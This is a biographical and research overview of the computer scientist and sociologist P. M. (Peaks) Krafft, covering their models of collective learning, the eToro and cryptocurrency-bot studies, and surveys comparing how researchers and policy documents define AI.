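# P. M. (Peaks) Krafft: from models of collective behaviour to critical study of AI

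## Krafft's education, posts and collaborators

P. M. (Peaks) Krafft is a computer scientist turned sociologist who teaches at the University of Edinburgh. Krafft, who uses the pronoun "they", earned a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2017 for work on mathematical models of how groups of people form accurate shared beliefs. By 2020 they had helped make a set of guides that help community advocates question the algorithms governments use. In 2022 they and two colleagues argued that technology companies had too much influence over a leading conference on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI).

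Krafft has studied related questions by fitting models to records of online behaviour, surveying AI researchers, reading policy documents and working alongside campaigners. Readers can therefore use Krafft's publications to compare what each method can establish.

Krafft's first field was computational social science, the study of social behaviour with large digital datasets, online experiments and computer models. Later they took up participatory design, in which a tool's intended users help decide what to make and how. Some of the later work appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, called FAT* until 2020), a leading venue for research on harms from algorithms.

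### Training in Massachusetts

Krafft earned an associate degree from Massasoit Community College in Massachusetts in 2007, then a bachelor's degree (2010) and a master's (2012) from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. These dates come from the title page of Krafft's doctoral thesis, *A Rational Choice Framework for Collective Behavior* (2017). Its long acknowledgments are the best public account of who shaped the early work.

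Krafft writes that the computer scientist Hanna Wallach may have done more than anyone else to shape their graduate career. Wallach introduced them to computational social science and guided their move into Bayesian machine learning, in which a program represents its conclusions as probabilities and updates them as data arrive. As an undergraduate, Krafft also worked with George Konidaris and with Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Krafft once proposed a "crowdsourced reinforcement learning artist" to Konidaris, who did not like the idea.

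Krafft says MIT admitted them as "an AI person". Professors Joshua Tenenbaum and Alex Pentland supervised the thesis. Tenenbaum, of the department of brain and cognitive sciences, builds statistical models of human thought. Pentland, of the MIT Media Lab, studies social behaviour through digital records. Krafft describes the two as opposites in manner: Pentland encouraged nearly everything and left Krafft free to choose projects, even when months went by without a meeting, while Tenenbaum was the more critical reader. By Krafft's account, both strongly influenced the questions Krafft pursued.

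Krafft defended the thesis on 7 July 2017, according to the MIT Media Lab's notice of the event (2017), and received the degree in September. Leslie Kaelbling and John Tsitsiklis, both professors of electrical engineering and computer science, completed the committee of four. Krafft now teaches sociology, but no one on the committee held a chair in that subject. The abstract in the notice ends with a discussion of how the thesis's models could inform the design of systems that combine people and software, so Krafft's interest in design goes back at least to the doctorate, before any of the work with community groups.

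### Postdoctoral work and Oxford

Krafft held several short research posts between the doctorate and the summer of 2019. Their Oxford Internet Institute staff profile, *Dr Peaks Krafft*, lists these in order but without separate dates. Krafft was a data science fellow at the University of Washington Information School, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, in the psychology department and Social Science Matrix, a social science institute. They were also a visiting scholar at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, and took part in Assembly, a programme that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran with the MIT Media Lab.

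From June 2019 to November 2020 Krafft was a Senior Research Fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society, and lectured in social data science. By then the stated purpose of their work had widened. According to the profile, Krafft wanted to connect computing, the social sciences and public interest organisations to promote social responsibility and social justice. Their subjects ranged from cryptocurrency markets and the flat earth community to autonomous weapons.

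Krafft seems to have mostly added to the methods of the MIT years rather than replaced them. The same profile still lists distributed AI, multiagent systems and Bayesian modelling among Krafft's areas of research. Its list of interests includes "Rational agent modeling" as well as "Historical materialism" and "Standpoint epistemology" (the study of how people's social position affects what they can know).

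### Young, Katell and the Critical Platform Studies Group

Krafft's closest collaborators in the later work have been Meg Young and Michael Katell. Both were at the University of Washington Information School, where Krafft had held a fellowship, when *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Young and colleagues, 2019) first described the guides for advocates. By June 2022 the three were at different institutions. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) lists Young at Cornell Tech in New York and Katell at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Krafft and Katell were still writing together in 2025. Karen Huang, whom Krafft thanks in the MIT thesis, joined the three for a study of how researchers and policymakers define AI.

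Much of this work carried the name of the Critical Platform Studies Group, or CritPlat, which Krafft co-directed while at Oxford. The Oxford Internet Institute describes it as an international research collective that set out to examine and intervene in the structures of power that software produces or reproduces. Its researchers used ethnography, spending time with the people concerned and observing how they worked, and aimed their results at policy. They studied the regulation of AI, government use of information technology, public understanding of AI, and the money that passes between the technology industry and universities.

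Unlike an ordinary research group, CritPlat seeks to intervene, as its products show. According to the ACLU of Washington's *Our Team*, the group directed the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, a set of guides for advocates, from April 2019 to April 2020. The ACLU of Washington, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, was a partner. In 2020, CritPlat also published *The A-Z of UAVs*, in the style of an illustrated alphabet about drones (UAVs).

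The toolkit came out in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. In a post at the time, *Our new toolkit poses critical questions about government technologies*, Krafft (2020) warned that the British government was rushing to adopt software whose data officials could later use for policing or immigration control. Krafft added that money spent on untested technology could not be spent on other things, and asked readers to put questions to their representatives. Krafft's University of Edinburgh profile, *Dr P M Krafft*, now refers to their leadership of CritPlat in the past tense.

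### London and the MA Internet Equalities

Krafft moved from Oxford to the University of the Arts London (UAL) to lead a master's degree at its Creative Computing Institute. The UAL announcement is undated, but it shows Krafft introducing the course at an open day in December 2020 and advertises the next one, in January 2021. This places the move in the winter of 2020–21.

Charlotte Webb designed the MA Internet Equalities and Krafft took charge of it near the start, although later biographies say that Krafft launched it. Webb is a co-founder of Feminist Internet, a non-profit organisation that works against inequality online. Austin (2020), in *UAL Creative Computing Institute launch MA Internet Equalities*, reported in May 2020 that Webb had developed the course and that teaching would begin that October. By the time UAL named Krafft as Course Leader, it was enrolling students for 2021.

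The course covers how internet technologies embed relations of power and how critics, artists and activists can change them. It drew on participatory design, digital ethnography and feminist research on how people use computers. The degree has continued since Krafft left, and UAL is recruiting for September 2027.

UAL introduced Krafft as a "values-driven computer scientist, academic and community organiser". It said their recent work concerned the social effects of technology, the accountability of people and institutions, anti-racism in organisations, and conflicts of interest arising from technology companies' funding. The last two would have been hard to predict from Krafft's MIT thesis alone.

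The published record does not appear to explain why Krafft's work changed. The Oxford, UAL and Edinburgh profiles describe the work but give no reason for the change. UAL lists an essay by Young, Krafft and Katell for the magazine *ACM Interactions*, *A Call for Scholar-Activism*, whose title names the kind of academic work they favoured. But the same list includes papers from 2019 and 2020 on disinformation campaigns, collective memory in online accounts of political events, and how users can change the rules of digital institutions. Those subjects are close to Krafft's earlier question of how groups come to agree.

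### Edinburgh: the genuine and the artificial

Krafft is now a Lecturer in Sociology at the University of Edinburgh, roughly equivalent to a US assistant professor, and co-directs two master's degrees in digital sociology. The university's profile gives no start date, but Krafft still listed UAL as their affiliation on the FAccT paper in June 2022 and was in Edinburgh's sociology department by April 2025, according to the university's *Reading Group* (2025).

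Krafft's University of Edinburgh profile describes their current research as a study of "the genuine and the artificial". The research covers AI, rumours and disinformation, financial bubbles and fads, museum collections, and gems and jewellery. Gems are a serious part of the work, and in 2025 Krafft earned a certificate from the Gemmological Association of Great Britain, which they list after their doctorate. These subjects all raise the question of how people decide that something is real, and what part instruments, institutions and other people's opinions play in the decision.

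In April 2025, Krafft and Morgan Currie, a colleague in science and technology studies, started the Edinburgh Authenticity Studies Reading Group. Its first concern was provenance, the record of where a thing came from. The announcement lists a doctored video of a local politician alongside an imitation diamond, a stolen identity on a credit card application and a forged painting. Currie and Krafft accept that each of these needs its own remedy but believe that common ideas underlie them all, which is still a conjecture. The group's website records nine gatherings up to April 2026, including a trip to the show "Fake" at the Edinburgh Fringe. The books range from Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* to Michael Power's *The Audit Society*, a study of why modern institutions check so much. The website does not list any results yet.

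Design Informatics' *BRAID x IDI Hybrid Seminar*, a notice for a talk Krafft gave at Edinburgh, lists them as a co-investigator on CREAATIF. The project examined how generative AI, which produces text, images and music, is affecting creative workers. According to Queen Mary University of London's *CREAATIF*, the team ran workshops and surveys with 335 people in 2024, in partnership with four British unions. The unions represent performers, musicians, writers, and broadcasting and theatre staff.

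Krafft wrote the main findings of *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) with fourteen co-authors. In the survey, 68% of all respondents and 86% of translators and other language workers thought generative AI had reduced their job security. Of all respondents, 19% said their security had "greatly diminished". About 31% said the technology had made them more productive. Men were more positive than women: 19% of men and 8% of women reported more choice over how, when and where they worked, while 16% of men and 32% of women reported less.

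These are workers' own judgements, gathered with the help of unions that have a stake in the matter. They cannot establish how many jobs AI has removed, but they are better evidence of how the work has changed. One translator told the researchers that clients no longer commissioned new work, only reviews of AI-generated text. Katell and colleagues cite other research on the loss of work, which found that advertisements for writing jobs on freelance platforms fell by 21% after the release of ChatGPT, and those for image creation by 17%.

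The project also touches on Krafft's interest in authenticity. CREAATIF's *Crafting Responsive Assessments of AI and Tech-Impacted Futures* warns that audiences lose trust when they cannot tell human work from AI output, and recommends "human made" labels and tools for tracing provenance. In December 2025 Krafft gave a departmental talk on a broader subject, which the University of Edinburgh's *Sociology Speaker Series* lists as "AI, ChatGPT, Life, Environment, and Empire".

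### Krafft's refusal to write with AI

Krafft does not use AI "for any form of writing," according to a note to prospective doctoral students in Krafft's University of Edinburgh profile. Krafft finds that AI-generated text is often formulaic and that research proposals written with it tend to lack originality. They also object to using AI for grammar, translation, copy-editing and brainstorming.

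Applicants must include a statement about their use of AI and a writing sample that they can confirm was written without it. Krafft says they keep "a close eye out" for AI use, but a supervisor must ultimately take the applicant's word. The rule is hardest on people who write in a second language and rely on software to correct their English. Krafft partly addresses this by stating a preference for an individual voice over polish.

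Krafft's reasons in the note concern creativity and authenticity, not the working conditions or corporate power that Krafft has written about elsewhere. Krafft also teaches a postgraduate course called Computational Methods and AI in Social Data Science, so the rule is not a refusal to deal with AI at all.

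## Models and experiments on how groups learn

Krafft's doctoral thesis is about how people with different aims and partial knowledge manage to act together. Krafft calls this collective intelligence and defines it as people's ability to accomplish their shared goals together. Krafft set out a general theory, then tested parts of it on a multiplayer game, a trading site and earlier experiments on cooperation.

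### When a group acts as one agent

Krafft starts from rational choice theory, in which a rational agent has beliefs about the world and a utility function that ranks outcomes, and acts to get the highest utility it can expect. A group meets the same standard if its members always take the combination of actions with the highest expected reward for the group, given everything that any of them has observed. Krafft shows that rational individuals can do this in every possible task if, and only if, they meet three conditions:

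- Aligned utilities: every member works for the group's reward and ignores their own.
- Aligned beliefs: every member holds the beliefs that all the group's observations together support.
- Aligned actions: when several plans are equally good, the members have a way to settle on the same one.

The proof is that members who agree on the goal and the facts can all work out the same list of best plans, then use a coordination rule to pick one. For each condition, Krafft also constructs a task that a group will fail if that condition is missing. Krafft's everyday example is a group of friends who agree to find the best burger in the neighbourhood, pool the reviews and their own experience, and let the youngest decide if two places tie.

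Krafft calls the result "nearly tautological" and expects real groups only to approach it, because each condition runs into a known impossibility result. For utilities, Arrow's theorem rules out any general method of combining people's preferences that is fair in every case. For beliefs, majority votes can contradict one another. If one person believes both P and Q, another believes only P, and a third believes only Q, then majorities believe P and believe Q, but only one person believes both. For actions, computer scientists have proved that two parties cannot guarantee that they will act together if their messages might get lost, no matter how many they send.

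Krafft proposes that much ordinary social behaviour evolved, biologically or culturally, partly to get round these obstacles. People seek out others like themselves, so members of a group have more similar aims. They also learn from one another and follow conventions such as driving on one side of the road. Krafft draws on findings from several fields to show that such behaviour could help groups get round the obstacles, but this does not show that it evolved for that reason. Krafft treats agreement here mainly as an achievement, but later defended open disagreement.

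To connect individuals with groups, Krafft adapts a method from David Marr, who studied the brain as an information-processing system. Krafft's version has four levels of analysis, which they illustrate with a queue at a deli:

- Computational level: the problem is to serve people in the order in which they arrived.
- Group algorithm: the queue as a whole maintains an ordered list.
- Individual algorithm: each customer keeps track of who is ahead.
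- Heuristic implementation: each customer simply stands behind that person.

No customer needs to know the whole list. In much of the thesis, Krafft looks for the same pattern, in which simple individual habits together produce a sophisticated calculation.

### Common p-belief

Krafft's work on aligned actions concerns two people who each want to go ahead with a plan only if the other will. Perfect coordination requires common knowledge, which means that each person knows a fact, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Common p-belief replaces this certainty with a probability p. Each person believes the fact is true with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that the other does too, and so on.

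Nobody could hold an endless series of beliefs in mind one by one. Krafft used an existing mathematical result to represent the series as a finite set of situations, and wrote an algorithm that calculates the level of common p-belief a person should perceive.

They then compared four models with data from other researchers' experiments, in which participants played a butcher and a baker. Each could earn 1.00 by working alone. On a good day they could earn 1.10 each by making hot dogs together, but anyone who tried this without the other earned nothing. With these payoffs, a purely rational player needs to be about 91% confident of success (1 ÷ 1.10) before cooperating.

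Participants cooperated often when a loudspeaker had announced the price to both, and seldom when they had no information about what the other knew. Cooperation rates were similar to each other in the two intermediate conditions, where a messenger gave participants partial information. The best-fitting model, in which people cooperate with a probability equal to the level of common p-belief they perceive, reproduced that similarity. Krafft considers the evidence only suggestive. The dataset was small, there was no separate test set, and Krafft chose some of the model's settings because they improved the fit.

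### A game with moving scores

Most of the thesis concerns aligned beliefs. Krafft first studied them in an online game based on an experiment with golden shiners, small fish that prefer dark water. Large groups of the fish could follow moving patches of darkness, though individual fish could not.

Krafft recruited 563 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The usable data came from 437 people in 224 groups of one to six. Each player steered an avatar for six minutes around a field where every point had a score. A high-scoring area moved about the field, while random noise created other peaks that soon vanished. Players could see their own score and everyone's movements, but not other players' scores. They earned a bonus of up to $1.25 based on their own results, and the instructions did not encourage them to work together.

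Larger groups scored higher when the noise was low. Each extra member was associated with an average score about 0.024 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.041). At that rate, members of a group of five would score about 0.1 more than a lone player. With medium noise, the increase per member was 0.007 and could have been zero. Nearly all of that increase came from one of the four fields Krafft used in that condition.

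To see how groups improved, Krafft classified players who circled in one place as exploiting a good spot, those who moved fast and straight towards another player as copying, and all others as exploring. Players with high scores mostly stayed put, while those with low scores explored or copied. When the high-scoring area moved, players on the edge of a cluster lost points first and began exploring. If one of them found a better spot and stayed, the others could follow, so the group slowly moved with the high-scoring area.

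Groups scored higher when they directed more of their copying at better-scoring players. Scores were hidden, so a copier had to judge from movement who was doing well. Krafft suggests that this judgment drew on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people think and want. The finding is a correlation, as Krafft acknowledges, and skilled players might both score well and choose better people to copy. People gained in groups of five, while fish in the original experiment improved only slightly in groups of 16, but the comparison is loose because people and fish have such different abilities.

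### Social sampling

Krafft's main model of how groups form beliefs is social sampling. It describes people choosing among many options whose quality they can judge only from unreliable signals, such as a trader's recent profits. A person first picks an option to consider, with a probability that depends on its popularity. The person then looks at the latest signal of its quality and decides whether to adopt it. Among people who adopt something, the chance of choosing option j is:

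pⱼᵞ × Lⱼ ÷ (the sum of p ᵞ × L over all options)

Here pⱼ is the option's popularity and Lⱼ is the likelihood of its latest signal if the option is good. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much weight people give to popularity. At γ = 0 they ignore it, and as γ grows they converge on the most popular option.

In an invented example with γ = 1, a good option produces a good signal 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time.

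| Option | Popularity | Latest signal | Likelihood | Popularity × likelihood | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Bad | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | Good | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | Good | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that total gives the new shares. Option A still leads after one bad signal, but by less. If the same signals came again, B would overtake A, with a share of 0.42 to A's 0.31.

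With γ = 1 the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which makes the updated probability of a hypothesis proportional to its earlier probability (the prior) times the likelihood of the new evidence under that hypothesis. Suppose that 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were the correct probabilities that A, B and C were the best option, given all past signals. After the new signals the correct probabilities are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, which are also the shares of people now choosing each option. Popularity therefore stores the group's past evidence, so nobody has to remember it.

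Other values of γ don't produce this match. At γ = 2, A's share would rise to 0.56 despite its bad signal. At γ = 0, it would drop to 0.25 because people would ignore everything the group had learned before.

The match is exact only under strong assumptions. The population must be very large, and everyone must use the same rule with the right likelihoods. One option must be better than the rest, and its quality must not change. The other options must produce good and bad signals equally often. Under these assumptions, the group carries out Thompson sampling, an algorithm that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, so people mostly choose what looks good but keep trying alternatives.

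In simulations with 10,000 agents and 100 options, social samplers learned far faster than individuals working alone and almost as well as a group that pooled all its information. When Krafft temporarily boosted the popularity of an inferior option, groups recovered if they had plenty of information about quality but could be misled if they had little.

### The test on eToro

Krafft tested the model on eToro, a site where amateur investors trade mainly in currencies. Users can follow another trader by setting aside money to copy that person's trades automatically. The site shows how many followers each trader has and how well they have done. *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) analysed a year of activity by 57,455 users, and Krafft developed the analysis in the thesis.

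Traders gained followers when they did well and lost them when they did badly, and these changes were much larger for traders who were already popular. Social sampling produces this pattern because it multiplies popularity by performance. Krafft compared it with five other models: one based on popularity alone, two based on performance alone, one that added the effects of popularity and performance, and a regression that combined them more flexibly.

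When Krafft adjusted for most traders having no followers, social sampling had the lowest prediction error, 597 against 619 for popularity alone. Without that adjustment, the additive model had a slightly lower error, 2.11 against 2.15. Social sampling also fitted the second year of data less well, because it underestimated how strongly high popularity attracts followers. The evidence that people combine popularity with performance is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact social sampling formula.

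Krafft then used each trader's past record to calculate the probability that the trader was good, and compared it with the trader's share of followers. If popularity works as a Bayesian belief, the two should rise together with a slope of 1.0. The fitted slope was about 1.5. Krafft describes this as "quite close", although popularity rose about 50% faster than predicted.

The estimates of γ also changed between the two versions. Krafft and colleagues had reported that γ = 1 fitted best, but in the thesis Krafft found that users reached this value on some days and often fell below it, with an overall estimate of about 0.73. If everyone used 0.73, the group would learn much less well than at γ = 1, but an individual facing eToro's actual popularity figures would lose little by using it. Krafft concluded that individual users were responding sensibly while the system as a whole fell short, and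 suggested that eToro redesign its interface so that people gave popularity its full weight.

The data are observational because Krafft recorded what users did but did not control what they saw. Advertising, outside reputation or a high place in the site's rankings could bring a trader new followers even if no one reasoned from the trader's popularity. Krafft also could not tell from the records how any one person decided, and a mixture of people using different rules could produce the same totals.

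### Later work on the trading data

Krafft continued this research after moving to London. Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) published a version of the work in *Cognition* as *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning*, with the psychologist Thomas Griffiths as a new co-author. They present the same central idea, that a simple individual rule can make a whole population track a Bayesian belief, and again test it on data from a trading platform.

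A later study of eToro, *When Influence Misleads* (2025), is much less favourable to social learning. Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, including Pentland, one of Krafft's thesis supervisors, used the same body of data and thank Krafft and Yaniv Altshuler for providing it. They studied 164,634 traders from April to October 2013, a later period than the year covered by Krafft's main analysis.

Joseph and colleagues found that popularity predicted whom people followed far better than performance did. Copied trades lost 0.61% on average, while trades the same users chose themselves lost 0.07%. Users who never copied anyone roughly broke even. Among users who copied, those who more often changed whom they copied did better than those who stayed with the same traders.

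The most serious problem for Krafft's model is that past performance did not predict future performance. Social sampling helps a group find the best option only if the quality of the options lasts long enough for the group to learn about it. If a trader's good month doesn't predict the next, popularity can accurately reflect past performance and still lead people to the wrong choice.

The two studies also support different designs for the site. Krafft wanted users to give popularity more weight, up to γ = 1. In simulations by Joseph and colleagues, reducing the weight of popularity relative to performance by 10% improved overall returns by 6.6%. Krafft's advice depends on popularity already being a good summary of the evidence, which the later results give reason to doubt.

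### Trading bots in a live market

To learn whether one person's trade causes others to follow, researchers need to make some trades at random. Krafft, Della Penna and Pentland (2018) did this in *An Experimental Study of Cryptocurrency Market Dynamics*. Between April and October 2015, their bots ran 310,222 trials across 217 cryptocurrencies on Cryptsy, an online exchange. In each trial, a bot randomly bought less than a cent's worth of a coin, sold less than a cent's worth or did nothing, then checked the market after 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

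Fifteen minutes after a bot bought, the latest trade had a 30% chance of also being a purchase, compared with 28% when the bot had done nothing. This effect was no longer detectable at 30 minutes. Because a few trades in these markets are very large, small changes in behaviour added up to 7% more buying by value. The extra purchases came to about $16,000, roughly 500 times what the bots had spent.

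The bots' sales did not lead to a larger share of selling. One possible reason is that a purchase raised the last price 78% of the time, whereas a sale lowered it only 38% of the time. Another is that only people who already owned a coin could sell it.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the eToro records, but it does not show why traders responded. They may have copied the purchase, reacted to the higher price or noticed a coin that the site had highlighted. Krafft and colleagues also could not tell how many responses came from other people's bots.

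The experiment raises questions about consent and harm. Cryptsy did not show who was behind a trade, so other users could not recognise the bots' orders or choose to stay out of the study. Other people spent the extra $16,000 on highly speculative assets. The bots' trades were small, but they may still have done harm, because the main finding was that very small trades can have much larger effects. Anyone who wanted to push up a price could also use that finding.

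Krafft and colleagues also note that an exchange earns more when people trade more, so it has a reason to design its site to encourage users to follow one another. Cryptsy marked recent price rises in green beside the list of coins and ran a chat room for traders. The experiment tested neither feature, but they argue that designers should weigh such choices against market stability.

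## Surveys and policy documents on what counts as AI

In 2019 and 2020, Krafft and colleagues studied disagreement over what the term "artificial intelligence" means. This disagreement matters in practice because officials can apply a law on AI only to systems they recognise as AI.

### Licence plate readers in Seattle

A surveillance ordinance is a city law that requires agencies to disclose surveillance technologies and submit them to public review. Seattle's council passed one on 1 September 2017, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* on licence plate readers. The city must publish a master list of its surveillance technologies and a series of impact reports, with input from city staff and designated community representatives. Katell and colleagues describe the law as one of the first and strongest of its kind. Berkeley, Cambridge and Nashville also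 passed surveillance ordinances.

In a 2019 case study in *Big Data & Society*, Young, Katell and Krafft examined how the staff carrying out the ordinance understood the technologies it covered. These included licence plate readers, which turn pictures of number plates into text, and booking photo comparison software, which uses facial recognition to search police photographs. Both relied on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. Yet staff did not consider any of the city's surveillance technologies to be algorithmic systems, according to a summary of the finding by Katell and colleagues. They thought about privacy and the data the tools collected.

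The ordinance still covered the tools, because it applied to surveillance technologies whatever staff called them. But staff who review a tool only for privacy may ask who keeps the data and for how long, but not how often the software misreads a plate or matches the wrong face. The study covered one city, so it is not evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. It led to a toolkit for community advocates and a larger study of whether AI researchers would classify the same tools differently.

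### Four types of definition

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and compared their definitions of AI with those in policy documents. They sorted the definitions into four types, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had set out in a standard AI textbook after comparing eight earlier definitions.

| Type | What makes a system AI | Example |
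|---|---|---|
| Human thinking | It processes information in ways inspired by human thought | Deutsche Telekom: machines that imitate human intelligence processes |
| Human behaviour | It does what people do, by whatever means | Alan Turing Institute: computers that do things for which people need intelligence |
| Ideal thinking | It reasons correctly by rules such as those of logic or statistics | Google: programming that "learns and adapts" |
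| Ideal behaviour | It succeeds at a specified task or goal | European Commission: systems that analyse their environment and act to achieve specific goals |

The first two definitions are human-type and the last two are ideal-type. A chess program that wins with moves no person would consider is AI by the ideal-behaviour test, even if it does not think like a human player.

There was already evidence that the field leaned towards ideal-type definitions. In 2003 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney classified 996 research works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook and put 987 of them in the ideal-type categories.

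### The surveys of researchers

Krafft and colleagues ran their two surveys in May and July 2019. They recruited for the first through two international AI mailing lists and through lists at four leading American universities and one British university. Of the 195 people who opened the survey, 103 finished it. The analysis used answers from 98 people who called themselves AI researchers or had published at one of five major AI conferences. For the second, they used two international lists and one American university list. 201 people opened that survey, 112 finished it and 86 met the same criteria.

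The respondents were people on mailing lists who chose to answer, not a random sample, so Krafft and colleagues compared respondents' gender and race with estimates for the field. They found them broadly similar. Women made up 25% of the first sample and 21% of the second, against an estimated 15–20% of people publishing in AI. The comparison does not test whether people interested in AI's social effects were more likely to reply. Krafft and colleagues also repeated the surveys with 108 and 44 people reached through social media and the team's professional networks. These samples did not rely on the mailing lists, but they may over-represent people who share the team's outlook.

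In the first survey, researchers rated six technologies without being given a definition of AI. The shares who agreed at least somewhat that each was AI-based were:

- Siri, Apple's voice assistant: 93%
- Licence plate readers: 80%
- Booking photo comparison software: 74%
- Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 60%
- A heat-sensing infrared camera: 11%
- Binoculars: 0%

Most researchers therefore considered the two tools to be AI, although Seattle's staff had not recognised them as algorithmic. This is the study's most direct evidence of a gap between researchers and officials, because it concerns specific products and does not depend on how anyone classified a definition.

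The evidence from written definitions is much weaker. Only 18 of the 98 researchers wrote a definition, and 13 of the 18 definitions (72%) were ideal-type. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 88%. Two members of the team classified the definitions independently, at first agreed on only 56% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. The respondents had also just rated six practical devices, which may have led them to think about what AI does.

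The second survey dealt with some of these problems. It asked researchers to choose the best of four example definitions and to say which of the four types was most important for characterising AI. On the first question, 65% chose an ideal-type definition, and on the second, 66% chose the ideal-type category. About a third still preferred to define AI by comparison with people.

### Forty policy documents

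For the other half of the comparison, Krafft and colleagues used an inventory of AI ethics guidelines kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit. The inventory held 83 documents in July 2019, and the team analysed 40 that were in English and had "artificial intelligence" in the title. Three coders classified each definition by its main emphasis, and at least two of them agreed in 95% of cases.

They classified 57% of the definitions as human-type. Another 15 documents, or 38% of the total, made recommendations about AI without defining it. Only 25 documents had a definition, so slightly more documents had no definition than had a human-type one. A missing definition may be the more serious problem for an official who must decide whether a law covers a plate reader.

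Krafft and colleagues also checked their results by searching for the word "human". The word appeared in 28% of researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents. This method does not rely on coders' judgment, but it treats any mention of humans as a comparison with them. It would count the definition the team eventually recommended as a comparison with humans, because that definition refers to "human-defined objectives".

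The documents came from governments, campaign groups and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, so they are an imperfect guide to what lawmakers think. The choice of titles may also have affected the result, because the search left out documents about "algorithms" or "automated decision systems", which would be more likely to deal with software already in use.

### Do human-type definitions distract from present harms?

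Krafft and colleagues argue that human-type definitions best fit hypothetical future technologies, while ideal-type definitions include more of the systems in use. They warn that regulators who think of AI as human-like may therefore focus too much on the future and too little on existing harms.

Their data show how documents defined AI, but the team did not measure how much space the documents gave to present harms or what policymakers did after reading them. Human-type definitions are also only weakly linked to future technology. The Alan Turing Institute's human-type definition covers number-plate readers, because people need intelligence to read a plate. A committee of the British House of Commons defined AI as statistical tools and algorithms that simulate human behaviour such as classification, which describes software in everyday use in 2019. An ideal-type definition can also easily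 include a future machine that pursues its goals better than any person.

*WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the World Health Organization, draws on earlier research that found policy documents switching between descriptions of human-like AI and of specific applications.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

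The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

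These results are evidence against the idea that worry about one kind of risk automatically displaces worry about the other. They do not settle the matter for policy, because Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines on members of the public, while Krafft and colleagues were concerned with definitions and regulators. Legislators who care equally about both risks may still have time to pass a bill on only one of them.

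### What AI researchers worry about

The first 2019 survey also asked researchers whether three issues were relevant to AI research and development. Oppression and discrimination seemed relevant to 83% of them, economic inequality to 82%, and existential threats to humanity to 42%. In a follow-up question, many respondents connected Siri and booking photo comparison software with discrimination, and several did so for plate readers.

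Krafft and colleagues took these answers as support for focusing on existing systems. But people could call all three issues relevant, so the answers do not show which they thought most urgent. Also, 42% is not a small share for a threat to humanity's survival.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which asked researchers to name their single greatest worry. It analyses responses from 4,260 people, mostly in universities. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). About 3% named existential risk. Bias was the main worry of 8% of women and 4% of men.

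The 3% and the 42% are compatible, because many people consider a danger relevant without ranking it first. The 3% also leaves out some worries about advanced AI, since O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%. The survey is also older than its publication date suggests, because researchers answered it in June and July 2024, before reasoning models arrived (Tech Brew, 2025).

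Researchers' views on existential risk may also depend on what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The correlation may exist because people who already take the danger seriously are more likely to read about it, but it is still a reason not to treat a poll of AI researchers as a measurement of the risk.

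More recent work gives less support to a sharp division between present and future harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it could fall far short of extinction.

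Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. But false information and the concentration of power were also in the top five. The chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even in a scenario with practical safeguards. These figures are experts' beliefs, and the broad definition of catastrophe makes high figures easier to reach. Still, they suggest that an expert can take discrimination or inequality seriously and also expect severe harm from more capable systems.

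### Human-like AI is no longer hypothetical

Krafft and colleagues' description of human-like AI as "hypothetical" is now out of date. Chatbots learn partly by imitating text that people have written, so software that reproduces human behaviour is in everyday use. By 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could also do some expert work. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 92% of respondents thought that agents working on their own could find software vulnerabilities faster than experts, and 82% thought they could match experts on specific cybersecurity tasks.

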